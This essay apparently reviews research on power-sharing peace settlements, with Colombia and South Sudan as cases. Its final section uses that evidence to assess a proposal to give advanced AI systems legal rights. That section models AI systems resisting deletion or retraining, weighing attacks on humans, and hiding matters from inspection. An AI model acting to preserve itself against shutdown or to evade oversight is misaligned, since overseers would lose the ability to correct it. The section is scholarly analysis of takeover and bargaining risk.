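A second limitation is that the study compares signing a power-sharing agreement with not signing one, rather than with signing a peace agreement that doesn't share power. Comprehensive agreements also contain much besides power-sharing, and outside governments may offer aid and other support at the same time. The study is therefore good evidence that these agreements as a whole reduce violence, but weaker evidence that power-sharing itself does.

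V-Dem's democracy ratings also rose modestly after comprehensive agreements, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Discrimination between political and social groups declined after all kinds of agreement, while the gaps between rich and poor, town and country, and men and women narrowed mainly after comprehensive ones. In a separate analysis of long-term changes within countries, less violence was linked most strongly to better access to justice and only weakly to free and fair elections.

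In their published abstract, Mueller and Rauh call such institutional changes crucial to explaining the fall in violence. They were more cautious in the 2023 version, where they described the changes as possible channels because the changes tend to happen together. Their result on justice does agree with Gates and colleagues' emphasis on courts.

### Whether sharing power rewards violence

Bell (2018), in *Political Power-sharing and Inclusion*, notes a common complaint that power-sharing rewards violence. Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler developed this argument from African cases. When mediators give ministries to rebel leaders, other ambitious politicians can see that taking up arms is a way into government, while those who stayed peaceful get nothing.

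Bormann and Savun find that excluded groups became more likely to rebel after another group had won autonomy by fighting. Their finding concerns autonomy rather than seats in government, and a weak state could explain both the concession and the later rebellions. Darfur is weaker evidence that concessions to one group encourage others to rebel. Its rebels launched their main attacks in 2003, while Sudan's government was negotiating with the southern rebels, but killings by the government's militias gave them reason enough to fight anyway.

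Even if the complaint is right, it has to be weighed against the war that a settlement ends. Suppose a settlement prevents 15,000 deaths, and a new rebellion would kill 20,000 people. The settlement would have to raise the chance of a new rebellion by more than 75 percentage points to cause more deaths, on average, than it prevented. The case for a settlement is much weaker if the old war was nearly over anyway, or if the settlement encourages rebels in several countries.

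Mueller and Rauh's results are useful here because they cover deaths from all organised violence in a country, including violence by groups that did not sign an agreement. On average, violence by new rebels did not cancel out the reduction in deaths within 18 months. The study does not capture rebellions that begin later or in other countries.

### Whether it preserves the divisions of the war

Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild object that power-sharing can entrench wartime divisions. If ministries belong to ethnic groups, politicians win them by leading their own group, which may be easiest if they accuse rivals of being too soft on the others. Each side can also use its veto to demand more. Bosnia's presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member, so a Jewish or Roma citizen who identifies with none of these groups can't run for it.

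Roeder and Rothchild prefer "power-dividing", in which the constitution protects civil liberties, leaves some matters outside government control, and splits the rest between institutions where different majorities can form. A farmer might then vote with farmers of another ethnicity on land and with religious allies on schools. Gates and colleagues' findings lend some support to power-dividing, which has much in common with their constraining arrangements.

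But a rebel army is unlikely to disarm in return for a bill of rights that its enemies will interpret. Bosnia's power-sharing arrangements have produced years of deadlock, yet the country has not returned to civil war since 1995. The objection may therefore apply more to the quality of government than to the risk of renewed war.

One compromise is to put a time limit on power-sharing. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 entitled every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to places in the cabinet, but only until 1999. Time limits reduce the risk of permanent deadlock, but a party that expects to be powerless when its guarantee expires has reason to fight before then.

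### Groups outside the agreement

A power-sharing agreement can satisfy its signatories and still leave other groups with reasons to fight. In Iraq, violence escalated dramatically after the first power-sharing agreement that followed the 2003 invasion. Mueller and Rauh note that Sunni tribes were not part of the agreement and that some of the insurgents later formed the Islamic State. However, Sunni insurgents were already fighting before the agreement, so it did not start their rebellion.

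Mozambique is a weaker example. Its 1992 agreement ended a war that had been killing about 150 people a month, and violence between the same two parties has never returned to that level. The jihadists who later took up arms in the north were not part of that agreement, but nobody could have offered them a share of power in 1992, before their insurgency began.

Martin Ottmann finds that personal and structural arrangements affect such outsiders differently. This is plausible because an office promised to a named commander gives outsiders nothing and shows them what a successful rebellion can gain, whereas a structural rule can give them a way in, as proportional elections do for any party with enough votes. But a fixed quota for the groups that fought the last war may shut everyone else out permanently.

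Inviting every armed group into the government is also risky, because each additional coalition partner makes fighting within the coalition more likely. A settlement can instead reserve a few offices for the groups that must disarm now and leave the rest open to election, so that groups without an army can compete for them.

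## What made negotiated settlements last

Many settlements fail, with or without power-sharing. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane 2019), a review written for mediators, reports that in a dataset of 216 peace agreements from 1975 to 2011, 58 per cent ended the violence for at least five years. *Mediating post-Civil War Peace* (Chen, Lyu and Flint 2024) used a different list and found nearly the same failure rate, with 32 of 79 agreements signed after the Cold War breaking down within five years.

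Fewer agreements count as successful when they are judged over a longer period. In *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict* (2026), Kumek, Duran and Çiçek compared 34 comprehensive agreements and counted an agreement as successful only if the next 15 years contained no year of armed conflict. Seventeen met this test. But the paper's scores imply that eight of the 17 failures had fighting in only one or two of those years, so allowing two years of fighting would raise the number of successes to 25. Mozambique's 1992 agreement passes the strict test partly because its 15 years ended in 2007, before low-level fighting between the same parties resumed in 2013.

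The failure rate also depends on whether fighting by groups that did not sign the agreement counts as failure. The 1996 agreement between the Philippine government and the Moro National Liberation Front has the lowest score of all 34, although a rival group that had rejected the deal did much of the later fighting. Sudan's 2005 agreement scores almost as low, largely because of other rebels, such as those in Darfur, but its two signatories kept to it closely enough for the south to become independent in 2011.

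### Negotiation compared with victory

A settlement usually leaves two organisations that can still fight, while a victory tends to destroy one of them. Roy Licklider tested this idea on 91 civil wars in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars* (1995). Settlements broke down more often than victories, but only in wars over ethnic or religious identity. In those wars, genocide followed victories more often than it followed settlements. In *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), Monica Toft also found that wars restarted more often after settlements than after victories, and that rebel victories were the most stable outcome.

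The advantage of victory looks weaker once researchers allow for selection bias. A government that can crush its opponents has little reason to negotiate, so settlements come mostly from wars against rebels strong enough to fight again. When Wucherpfennig corrected for this, power-sharing kept the peace at least as well as victory did.

It can also be hard to tell a settlement from a victory. Angola's 1994 agreement provided for several kinds of power-sharing and had strong international support, but the war resumed. The 2002 agreement provided for much less, and the two sides have not gone back to war. By then the army had killed the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, and beaten most of his forces. Kumek and colleagues count 2002 as a successful negotiated agreement, though the army's victory probably explains more of that peace than the agreement's terms do.

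Even if victory brings a more durable peace, a government that holds out for it may lose, or may end up negotiating after many more people have died.

### Guarantees and peacekeepers

Walter argues that solving the commitment problem requires a third party to protect the rebels while they disarm. She studied 41 civil wars and counted a settlement as successful if the parties negotiated it, the opposition survived as an organisation and peace lasted five years. Settlements with an outside guarantee succeeded more often, especially when the guarantee was stronger. She ranked guarantees by strength, from a public promise, through at least 500 troops, to at least 10,000.

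Outsiders might offer guarantees only where they already expect peace to hold. To check this, Walter reexamined the 17 wars in which the parties had negotiated and found that they carried out their agreements when foreign troops arrived and stopped when the troops left. Kane cites several later studies that also link guarantees to longer peace. But outsiders may break their guarantees. Hartzell and her coauthors point out that rebels have to ask how long the foreign troops will stay and who will control the army once they have gone.

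Walter also made the stronger claim that enemies can cooperate only when an outsider enforces the terms. This seems wrong. South Africa's 1993 agreement and Bangladesh's 1997 agreement provided for no monitors, peacekeepers or other international assistance, and both lasted the full 15 years in Kumek and colleagues' data.

Peacekeepers usually have a more modest job than guarantors. They watch ceasefire lines, report violations and stop accidental clashes from spreading, but they rarely have the strength to defeat an army that decides to fight. Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), found that they tend to go where peace is most fragile, which makes them look less effective than they are. After accounting for this, she found that war was much less likely to resume where peacekeepers were present. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2021), a review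 of later research by Walter, Howard and Fortna, found that many studies using different methods also linked peacekeeping to less violence and longer peace.

Not every study finds that UN peacekeepers help agreements last. In Chen and colleagues' main model, agreements with peacekeepers had about twice the risk of breaking down, though the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. The model adjusts for the length and intensity of the war but not for state weakness or poverty, so the higher risk may reflect the UN sending peacekeepers to weaker or poorer countries. Selection could also make peacekeepers look more effective than they are, because the UN normally needs the parties' consent, and parties that intend to cheat have reason to refuse it.

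### Terms that make cheating harder

Some agreements make a surprise attack harder to launch or easier to detect. Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun studied 48 civil war settlements from 1945 to 2005 and found that peace lasted longer when the terms separated the armies, sealed the borders and sent foreign forces home. These terms reduce fear, because an army needs time to cross a buffer zone. In a second study, of 51 settlements, they looked at terms that reduce uncertainty. War was less likely to return if outsiders monitored the agreement, particularly if each side had to report its military strength and outsiders could verify the figures.

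Including more types of provision may also help a settlement last. Madhav Joshi and Michael Quinn counted how many of 27 types appeared in each of 196 agreements, and found that those with more types lasted longer. They see the additional provisions as insurance, because if a government fails to reform the courts, the former rebels still have police reform and seats in parliament.

The main objection is that strong terms may reflect good intentions without themselves helping peace last. A government that plans to attack will not want inspectors in its barracks, and Kane advises mediators to treat reluctance to accept detailed monitoring as a warning sign. If that advice is sound, strong terms are associated with long peace partly because the parties willing to sign them were more likely to keep the peace anyway. The same terms might do less to prolong peace if a mediator had to talk a reluctant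 government into them.

### Carrying out an agreement in steps

Enemies who don't trust each other can exchange concessions a little at a time. In Aceh in 2005, the rebels agreed to hand over their weapons in four stages, with Indonesia withdrawing some of its troops at each stage. If Indonesia had kept its troops in place after the first stage, the rebels would still have had most of their weapons.

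Disarming in stages lets rebels gather evidence about the government while they can still act on it. It doesn't fully solve the commitment problem, because a patient government could behave well until the last stage is complete and then cheat, when the rebels are just as disarmed as if they had handed over everything on the first day.

The Peace Accords Matrix, a project of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, tracks how far the parties to a peace agreement have carried out 51 kinds of provision in the ten years after signing. Joshi and Quinn found that peace lasts longer when the parties carry out more of the agreement. In a simple count of Kumek and colleagues' cases, 11 of the 16 agreements with high implementation lasted 15 years, compared with six of the other 18.

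But implementation may be a sign of peace as well as a cause of it. Suppose two governments each carry out a tenth of their agreement every year, but after three years an unrelated quarrel restarts one of the wars. Ten years after signing, one agreement is 100 per cent complete and the other 30 per cent. A researcher would see high implementation alongside lasting peace, although implementation had no effect in either country. Leaders who have privately decided to stop fighting will also find it easier to pass the laws they promised.

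Comparing implementation in the first two years with peace in later years would remove the problem in this example, but not the influence of the leaders' intentions. To remove that influence as well, researchers would need something that delayed implementation for reasons unrelated to the conflict, such as a donor's budget crisis.

The order of the steps may also matter, especially the timing of elections. Thomas Flores and Irfan Nooruddin found that early elections after a peace agreement hasten the return of violence, particularly in countries with little experience of democracy. Joshi and coauthors, using 34 comprehensive agreements, found the best prospects for peace where the parties formed a transitional government, released prisoners and granted amnesties before holding elections. Countries that manage this may be the ones where the parties already got on better.

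### Mediators who stay after the signing

Mediators often leave once the parties have signed an agreement, just as the dangerous period begins. Chen and colleagues argue that mediators who stay can pass on reliable information, settle disputes over the agreement's meaning and keep foreign governments interested. They found no detectable effect of either mediated design or mediated implementation by itself, so they added a term for agreements that had both.

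| Mediator's role | Risk of breakdown compared with no mediator |
|---|---|
| Helped design the agreement only | 8.2 times as high |
| Helped carry it out only | 4.0 times as high |
| Both | About a third lower |

Agreements with a mediator at both stages therefore did far better than agreements with a mediator at only one, but only somewhat better than agreements the parties handled alone. The second comparison is the one that matters to parties deciding whether to invite a mediator at all. It is also hard to believe that a mediator who helps write an agreement and then leaves makes it eight times as likely to collapse. The model estimates 15 coefficients from 32 breakdowns, which is very little data for so many estimates, and mediators may leave because they see that a peace process is failing.

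### Some ability to resist if cheated

An outside guarantee would matter less if each side could still protect itself, which may explain a surprising result that Kane describes. Hoddie and Hartzell separated four kinds of power-sharing in the 38 settlements they studied. Shares of territory and of the security forces were associated with longer peace, while political and economic shares showed no detectable benefit. A group with its own region, or with officers in the army, is harder to attack than a group with only cabinet posts. Several later studies have replicated the basic result.

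Whatever allows a group to defend itself also allows it to attack, which was the original reason for expecting settlements to fail. Chen and colleagues found that agreements promising rebels a place in the army had about 75 per cent less risk of breaking down. But once the government had kept that promise, the risk was about 1.6 times that of agreements without it. They suggest that army posts may give rebels the means to fight again. This result contradicts Hoddie and Hartzell's finding that peace lasted longer where the parties fully carried out their military terms, and both results rest on few cases. Kane reviews other research that links longer peace to programmes that disarm fighters and return them to civilian life, which also counts against leaving rebels armed.

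The evidence on territory is more consistent. In Chen and colleagues' data, a promise of territorial self-rule is associated with about 85 per cent less risk, and no agreement broke down after the government had passed the necessary law. But fewer than 3 per cent of their observations had both the promise and the law, so they can't tell how much the law itself helps.

### Combinations of terms in 34 agreements

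The conditions may work only in combination. Kumek and colleagues looked for such combinations in agreements signed from 1989 to 2007. They used a form of qualitative comparative analysis, the method that Lindemann and Wimmer applied to excluded groups, and scored each agreement from 0 to 1 on how fully it met each of five conditions. The table below is a simple count that treats a condition as present if its score is above 0.5.

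| Condition | Lasted 15 years with it | Lasted 15 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of political, military and economic power-sharing | 11 of 23 | 6 of 11 |
| Justice terms in at least 10 of 12 areas, such as amnesty, rights and reparations | 6 of 9 | 11 of 25 |
| Reform in at least 13 of 16 areas, such as courts, police and elections | 11 of 17 | 6 of 17 |
| At least two of monitoring, peacekeeping and other international assistance | 12 of 24 | 5 of 10 |
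| Roughly four-fifths of the agreement carried out | 11 of 16 | 6 of 18 |

No condition was necessary for lasting peace. Reform and implementation show the clearest differences, while power-sharing and international assistance show almost none. One would expect this weak result if parties and mediators add those two in the hardest cases. Kumek and colleagues identified five combinations of conditions that they consider sufficient for success.

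| Combination | Agreements | Lasted 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Power-sharing, reform and high implementation | 9 | 8 |
| Power-sharing, international assistance and high implementation | 9 | 8 |
| Reform and international assistance, with little power-sharing | 2 | 2 |
| Little power-sharing and limited justice terms | 9 | 4 |
| Limited justice terms, limited reform and little international assistance | 5 | 3 |

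The top two rows share seven agreements, including those for Bosnia, El Salvador, Liberia and Aceh. The bottom two rows are odd because they list only terms that the agreements lacked, and several of those agreements failed. These rows qualify because the method gives an agreement followed by a single year of fighting a score of 0.47, just short of a success. Some of these agreements also followed a military victory, as in Angola in 2002.

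Together, the combinations cover all 17 successes and eight failures. The other nine agreements all failed, each with at least four years of fighting. Two of them, Burundi's in 2000 and Sudan's in 2005, had every condition except high implementation, so an excellent agreement text is not enough. But Burundi's implementation score was 0.49. At 0.51, both of the strongest combinations would have included it, a failure with about nine years of war.

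The five conditions can combine in 32 ways, and 14 of those combinations have no cases. Kumek and colleagues say that their combinations describe patterns and do not show causation. The problem with implementation also applies here, since renewed fighting in the first ten years would lower an agreement's implementation score.

### Colombia and South Sudan in late 2026

Two current agreements can be used to check these findings. Colombia's government and the FARC began formal talks in 2012. Gomez Suarez (2026) recounts in *Colombia’s lessons for peace* that voters narrowly rejected their accord in October 2016, after which the two sides revised it to meet most of the opponents' demands and Congress ratified it. South Sudan's 2018 agreement was meant to end a war that began in 2013 between the forces of President Salva Kiir and those of a rival leader, Riek Machar. It led to a joint government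 in 2020.

Colombia and South Sudan have fulfilled similar shares of the commitments in their peace agreements. Colombia had fulfilled 36 per cent after ten years, according to Kroc Institute figures in MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026). AllAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026) gives an estimate by Christian Aid and its partners of 37 per cent for South Sudan by July 2026. The two organisations may not count in the same way, but the outcomes are so different that the overall share of commitments fulfilled can't explain them.

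Navarro's *A diez años del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) reports that about 85 per cent of more than 14,300 registered former FARC fighters remain within the law. Others, including Iván Márquez, went back to war, and Colombia still has other armed groups. The peace agreement therefore looks like a success if judged by the conduct of most of its signatories, but a failure if judged by the conduct of all rebels. Las2orillas' *A 10 años del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) reports that Colombia's ombudsman found progress in returning fighters to civilian life but worsening security.

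Colombia also shows what rebels fear when they disarm. MercoPress reports that more than 500 former fighters have since been killed and that the present government regards the agreement as a mistake. According to Il Post's *Dieci anni dopo, l'accordo di pace in Colombia sta funzionando poco* (2026), President Abelardo de la Espriella is gradually emptying it of content. This is close to what the theory predicts, since the FARC no longer has an army to hold the state to its word. Still, most of the former fighters have not returned to war, perhaps because they lack the means, or because many have jobs and families to lose.

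In South Sudan, the signatories are fighting again. Clashes between government and opposition forces escalated in early 2025, and the government placed Machar under house arrest that March. He is now on trial for treason, murder and crimes against humanity, which he denies, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026). The joint government ended in September 2026. AllAfrica cites records of 3,250 deaths from political violence between January and 22 November, including deaths in communal fighting. A study that measured only whether Kiir and Machar returned to full-scale war within five years might have counted this agreement as a success.

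The agreement made Machar first vice-president, and South Sudan already had a large UN peacekeeping mission. These are two of the conditions that researchers recommend most often. But the parties never fully deployed the unified army they had promised. Both kept their own forces, which did not protect Machar from arrest but left his followers able to fight afterward. A 2025 evaluation found that the peacekeepers generally reacted to violence instead of preventing it. Government obstruction may be one reason. Their failure is weak evidence about the average effect of peacekeepers, because the UN sends them to hard cases like South Sudan.

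South Sudan also plans to hold elections before it has a permanent constitution or a census, an order that researchers warn against. Kiir signed an amendment allowing this in July 2026 (Lasuba 2026, *President Kiir signs peace agreement amendment clearing legal path for December polls*). The electoral commission has since moved the vote from December to 11 February 2027.

The contrast suggests that how the parties handle their armies matters more than the share of commitments they fulfil. Two cases can't prove this, because Colombia is also richer, has stronger courts, and has a state that reaches more of its territory.

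### How strong the evidence is

| Condition | Strength of the evidence | What could overturn the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee from outside | Moderate as a help, weak as a necessity | Proof that outsiders mainly guarantee agreements that would have lasted anyway |
| Peacekeepers | Fairly strong, across many studies | Proof that the need for consent steers them towards parties that already want peace |
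| Monitoring and separated armies | Moderate, from about 50 settlements | Equally long peace where trusting parties did without such terms |
| Reforms in many areas | Moderate | No benefit where mediators pressed reluctant parties to add them |
| High implementation | Strong as a sign of peace, weaker as a cause | Equally long peace where outside events, such as a loss of funding, delayed implementation |
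| Elections only after the main concessions | Moderate, from few agreements | Proof that only parties already on good terms manage to wait |
| A mediator before and after signing | Weak, from one model with 32 breakdowns | A larger sample, or proof that mediators leave processes that are failing |
| Territory kept by the former rebels | Moderate for the promise, very thin for the practice | Breakdowns after governments have passed self-rule laws |
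| Armed force kept by the former rebels | Mixed | A larger study that separates posts in a joint army from private armies |

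## What the record implies for granting rights to AI systems

Peace settlements often fail because neither side can rely on the other's promises. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using trade to get around this problem between humans and AI systems. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. By advanced, they mean systems that are about as capable as humans, can plan strategically, and have some goals that humans don't share. Their argument depends only on how such systems would act to get what they want, not on whether the systems are conscious.

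### Trade against attack

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will want to replace a system whose goals differ from its own, and that the system will want to prevent this. They give each side two options, with these payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
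| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A human attack here includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked.

A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably prevent conflict, because anything it gives the AI comes from humans. An AI will obey an owner who exploits it only if it gets more than the 1,000 it expects from fighting, and the owner will prefer this arrangement only if they keep more than the 3,000 available from leaving the AI alone. A total of 5,000 can meet both conditions, but if attacks cause greater losses and the total is only 3,999, no such law can.

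Contracts create value rather than transferring it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes are small. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

That figure values later gains the same as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. If a gain in the next round is worth *d* times the same gain now, trading for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995 their claim holds, and trade overtakes attack after about 3,583 rounds. At 0.999, trading for ever is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

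Whether 0.9994 is a demanding condition depends on how often the two sides trade.

| Length of a round | Gains from trade in a year, before discounting | Highest yearly discount at which trade beats attack |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 1,095 | 20% |
| A week | 156 | 3% |
| A month | 36 | 0.7% |
| A year | 3 | 0.06% |

The discount factor, *d*, has to reflect the AI's doubt that trade will continue as well as its impatience. With daily rounds, even a perfectly patient AI would do better to attack if it thought there was more than about a 20 per cent chance each year that humans would end the trade. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains would relax the condition. With gains of 30 a round, *d* would need to exceed only 0.994. The model therefore can't show that trade keeps the peace without evidence on how large the gains would be.

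### The evidence cited for peace through trade

The article's introduction suggests that the gains from trade may explain why countries that respect the economic rights of marginalised minorities tend to have less domestic strife. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), an earlier summary, makes the same claim without the "may". Such a finding would be very relevant, because AI systems would live under human governments, as minorities do. But Salib and Goldstein support the claim with a note that leads to a trial with Israeli investors, which they cite alongside a study of Indian cities, and neither study compares countries.

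*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) compares Hindu-Muslim riots across cities. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had an advantage in Indian Ocean trade because pilgrimages to Mecca and elsewhere created markets that Hindus couldn't easily enter. Hindus in port towns therefore gained from having Muslim traders as neighbours. Between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had ended that advantage, these medieval ports were about one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots as similar towns. From 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone.

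Tolerant towns might simply have attracted more traders, so Jha looked at towns that had become ports because the medieval coastline gave them a sheltered harbour, and found a similar reduction in violence. The ports were also poorer and more ethnically mixed than other towns, so one would expect them to have more riots.

In Jha's theory, trade brings peace over the long run only if each group offers something the other can't easily copy or seize, and if the groups can share the gains peacefully. In medieval towns without ports, skilled Hindu and Muslim craftsmen were more likely to compete, and the presence of skilled crafts left a legacy of more violence. The study therefore supports part of the mechanism that Salib and Goldstein rely on, but it concerns riots between neighbours, not rebellion against a government. It also compares towns with different trading histories, not groups with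 and without legal rights.

Before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or to receive financial assets worth about $50 or $100. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and their holders could trade them for up to seven weeks. Support for parties sceptical of peace talks was 36 per cent in the control group and 4 to 5 percentage points lower among the investors. Support for parties that favoured talks was 25 per cent in the control group and 4 to 6 points higher among the investors. Voting intentions still differed a year later.

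Nobody in this trial received new rights, and the participants belonged to the stronger side in the conflict. The effect was at least as strong among people who had sold their assets before the election, so having money at stake on election day doesn't explain it. Jha and Shayo think following the markets led people to reassess what the conflict was costing their country. For the AI proposal, the trial is mainly evidence about whether humans would become more willing to make concessions, and it provides little evidence about whether an AI with property would be less willing to attack.

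Salib and Goldstein also cite research on trade between countries, including a 1999 survey that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. This research offers broader support, but trading countries have their own armies and governments, which private-law rights would not give AI systems.

### Whether agents without rights have reason to resist

The proposal rests on four premises: that agents denied rights have reason to resist, that private-law rights remove enough of that reason, that humans can credibly grant those rights, and that granting them does not make a later attack more attractive. Civil wars are at least a reasonable place to look for evidence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) suggests that humans and AI systems might come to resemble two ethnic groups in one country, and that the danger of civil war would be greatest in weak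 states.

The record supports the premise that mistreated groups have reason to resist, since exclusion from government and a first wave of ethnic killings are both associated with more rebellion. But these findings concern political power and physical danger. The closest cross-national evidence on economic rights counts against the premise, since Jakobsen and de Soysa found that restrictions on social, political and economic rights had no direct effect on civil war. They studied whole countries, however, so they could have missed the effect of denying such rights to one group.

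Salib and Goldstein go further and treat conflict as practically assured if AI systems of this kind have no rights. Yet excluded human groups with serious grievances start no new conflict in almost any given year. That rate isn't a forecast for AI, because many excluded groups are too weak or too scattered to fight, while the article deliberately sets aside AI systems that humans can easily control. It does show that a reason to resist is far from enough to produce an attack.

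Whether granting rights reduces the overall risk of attack depends on how high the early risk is without them. Suppose rights halve the risk of an early attack but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a later one. If the early risk is 90 per cent, the combined risk falls to about 48 per cent. If the early risk is only 4 per cent, the combined risk rises to about 5 per cent.

### Whether contracts and property remove enough of that reason

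The right to sue for harm has the best support from human conflicts, where threats seem to deter people better if those who obey stay safe. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that punishment can't deter AI systems that expect to be deleted whatever they do. If these systems had rights, they would have something to lose, so a court could fine them or ban them from a trade. The parallel is fairly close, though the evidence on indiscriminate violence is mixed.

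The evidence for granting contract and property rights is less direct. India's guarantee of paid work suggests that people with income to lose are harder for rebels to recruit, and Fjelde and de Soysa found more peace where people trusted banks. Neither result shows that a group able to fight its government would no longer want to if it were allowed to trade freely.

Trading minorities have also suffered violence and expropriation despite, or because of, their commercial success. Jha mentions the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe. The traders were the victims in these cases, but that is still a problem for the proposal, which has to restrain humans as well as AI systems.

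It is also unclear whether Jha's condition about copying would hold, since AI systems may learn to do everything that humans do. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own tax return in half an hour, but she makes more money by giving the job to an accountant who charges $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better. If it were short of energy, it might prefer to take the energy that humans need to live. Comparative advantage can therefore make trade worthwhile without making theft unattractive, but Jha's theory requires protection against both copying and seizure.

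Most of the human evidence concerns a share in political power, which the proposal leaves out. Salib and Goldstein call political rights "probably superfluous" in their introduction, although they later write that their framework makes no strong prediction about them. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can usually rely on their contracts even though they can't vote. This shows that private-law rights can survive without political ones, but not that they would satisfy a group strong enough to rebel.

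Goldstein's paper instead suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. This is closer to what the record supports. But rulers often exclude strong rivals for fear of a coup, and an AI with a place in government might also be better able to seize control of it.

### Whether AI systems could believe the grant

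Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a simple contract not to fight would fail, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. They rely instead on many small contracts that courts can enforce, and on both sides' interest in continuing to trade. This reduces the commitment problem, but a legislature could still repeal the law that makes the contracts enforceable, or tax away the proceeds.

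Governments often take back autonomy they have granted, and groups that lose it seem especially likely to rebel. If AI systems reacted the same way, granting them rights and later withdrawing those rights could be more dangerous than never granting any.

Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would lose their own gains from trade if they repealed AI rights. The Israeli trial slightly supports this, since exposure to markets made members of the stronger side more willing to compromise. But in Jha's theory, a strong group in a crisis may care so much about the present that it seizes its partners' profits and gives up future trade. Clean elections seem to reduce the risk of civil war only where a capable parliament or independent courts also limit the government. AI systems without a vote would depend entirely on those limits.

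Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights early would be reversible, because humans would probably unite to override the rights if some AI systems did something very frightening. That may reassure humans, but it makes the grant harder for AI systems to believe, since a system could expect to lose its rights because of what another system had done. People who stay out of a rebellion face the same problem when repression is indiscriminate.

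In the model, peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. Even with contract rights, each side would rather attack if it expects the other to, so mutual attack remains possible. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, the AI does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

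AI companies could make promises to their models without waiting for legislation, such as promising to preserve a retired model or to give a model a share of what it earns. A model could not enforce such a promise under present law, and Salib and Goldstein note that owners may go back on these deals at will. A company could make the promise to an outside trustee with the right to sue, but the model would then have to trust the trustee not to release the company. A company might still build a reputation for keeping such promises if it kept them even when doing so was expensive.

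Companies may also have reason to resist a general law. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, discusses whether a company could profitably make AI systems with rights. If a system could keep its earnings or work for someone else, its maker might never recover the cost of training it. The firms that know most about these systems would then have a motive to lobby for repeal.

### Whether rights make a later attack more attractive

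An AI could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if they turned an AI that humans could still resist into one that no longer feared humans or needed to trade with them. They think this is unlikely because such an AI would have to be extremely powerful.

Their model can't settle the question, because it assumes that a late attack yields no more in total than an early one. An attack at any point fixes each side's total payoff at the figure in the original table. An AI that attacked after 1,667 rounds would end with 5,000, as though it had lost the 5,001 it had already earned. If it could keep those earnings, it would end with 10,001. Only the trade still to come would then give it a reason to hold back.

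The gain from attacking may also grow. With *d* at 0.9995, all future trade is worth 6,000, so peace would fail once the value of a successful attack rose from 5,000 to more than 6,000. Humans who expected this would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights which create value avoid this problem. However, peace also creates value in Powell's model of war, and bargaining still breaks down if power shifts by more than the value peace creates. Trade increases that value, which makes a breakdown less likely but still possible.

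In human conflicts, concessions can give a group the means to fight later. Control of a regional parliament helped the Abkhaz, and agreements that promised rebels posts in the army did worse once governments kept the promise. These concessions gave rebels offices or weapons, which are more directly useful in war than a bank account.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Goldstein also favours a cap on increases in capability and better measurement of what AI systems can do, because neither humans nor AI systems can easily judge their chances in a war without precedent.

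The record of monitored peace settlements offers moderate support for inspection, although parties that intend to keep the peace are probably more willing to accept it. An AI system's willingness to be inspected might therefore be evidence about its intentions, unless the system expected to hide what mattered.

None of this would help against an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses. A reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein's online introduction to the paper, commented that working out how to negotiate with humans is a small part of an ant's survival problem. Goldstein agrees that bargaining models do not apply when one side is that much stronger. Evidence from rebellions doesn't cover this case either, because even governments that crushed their opponents usually suffered some losses.
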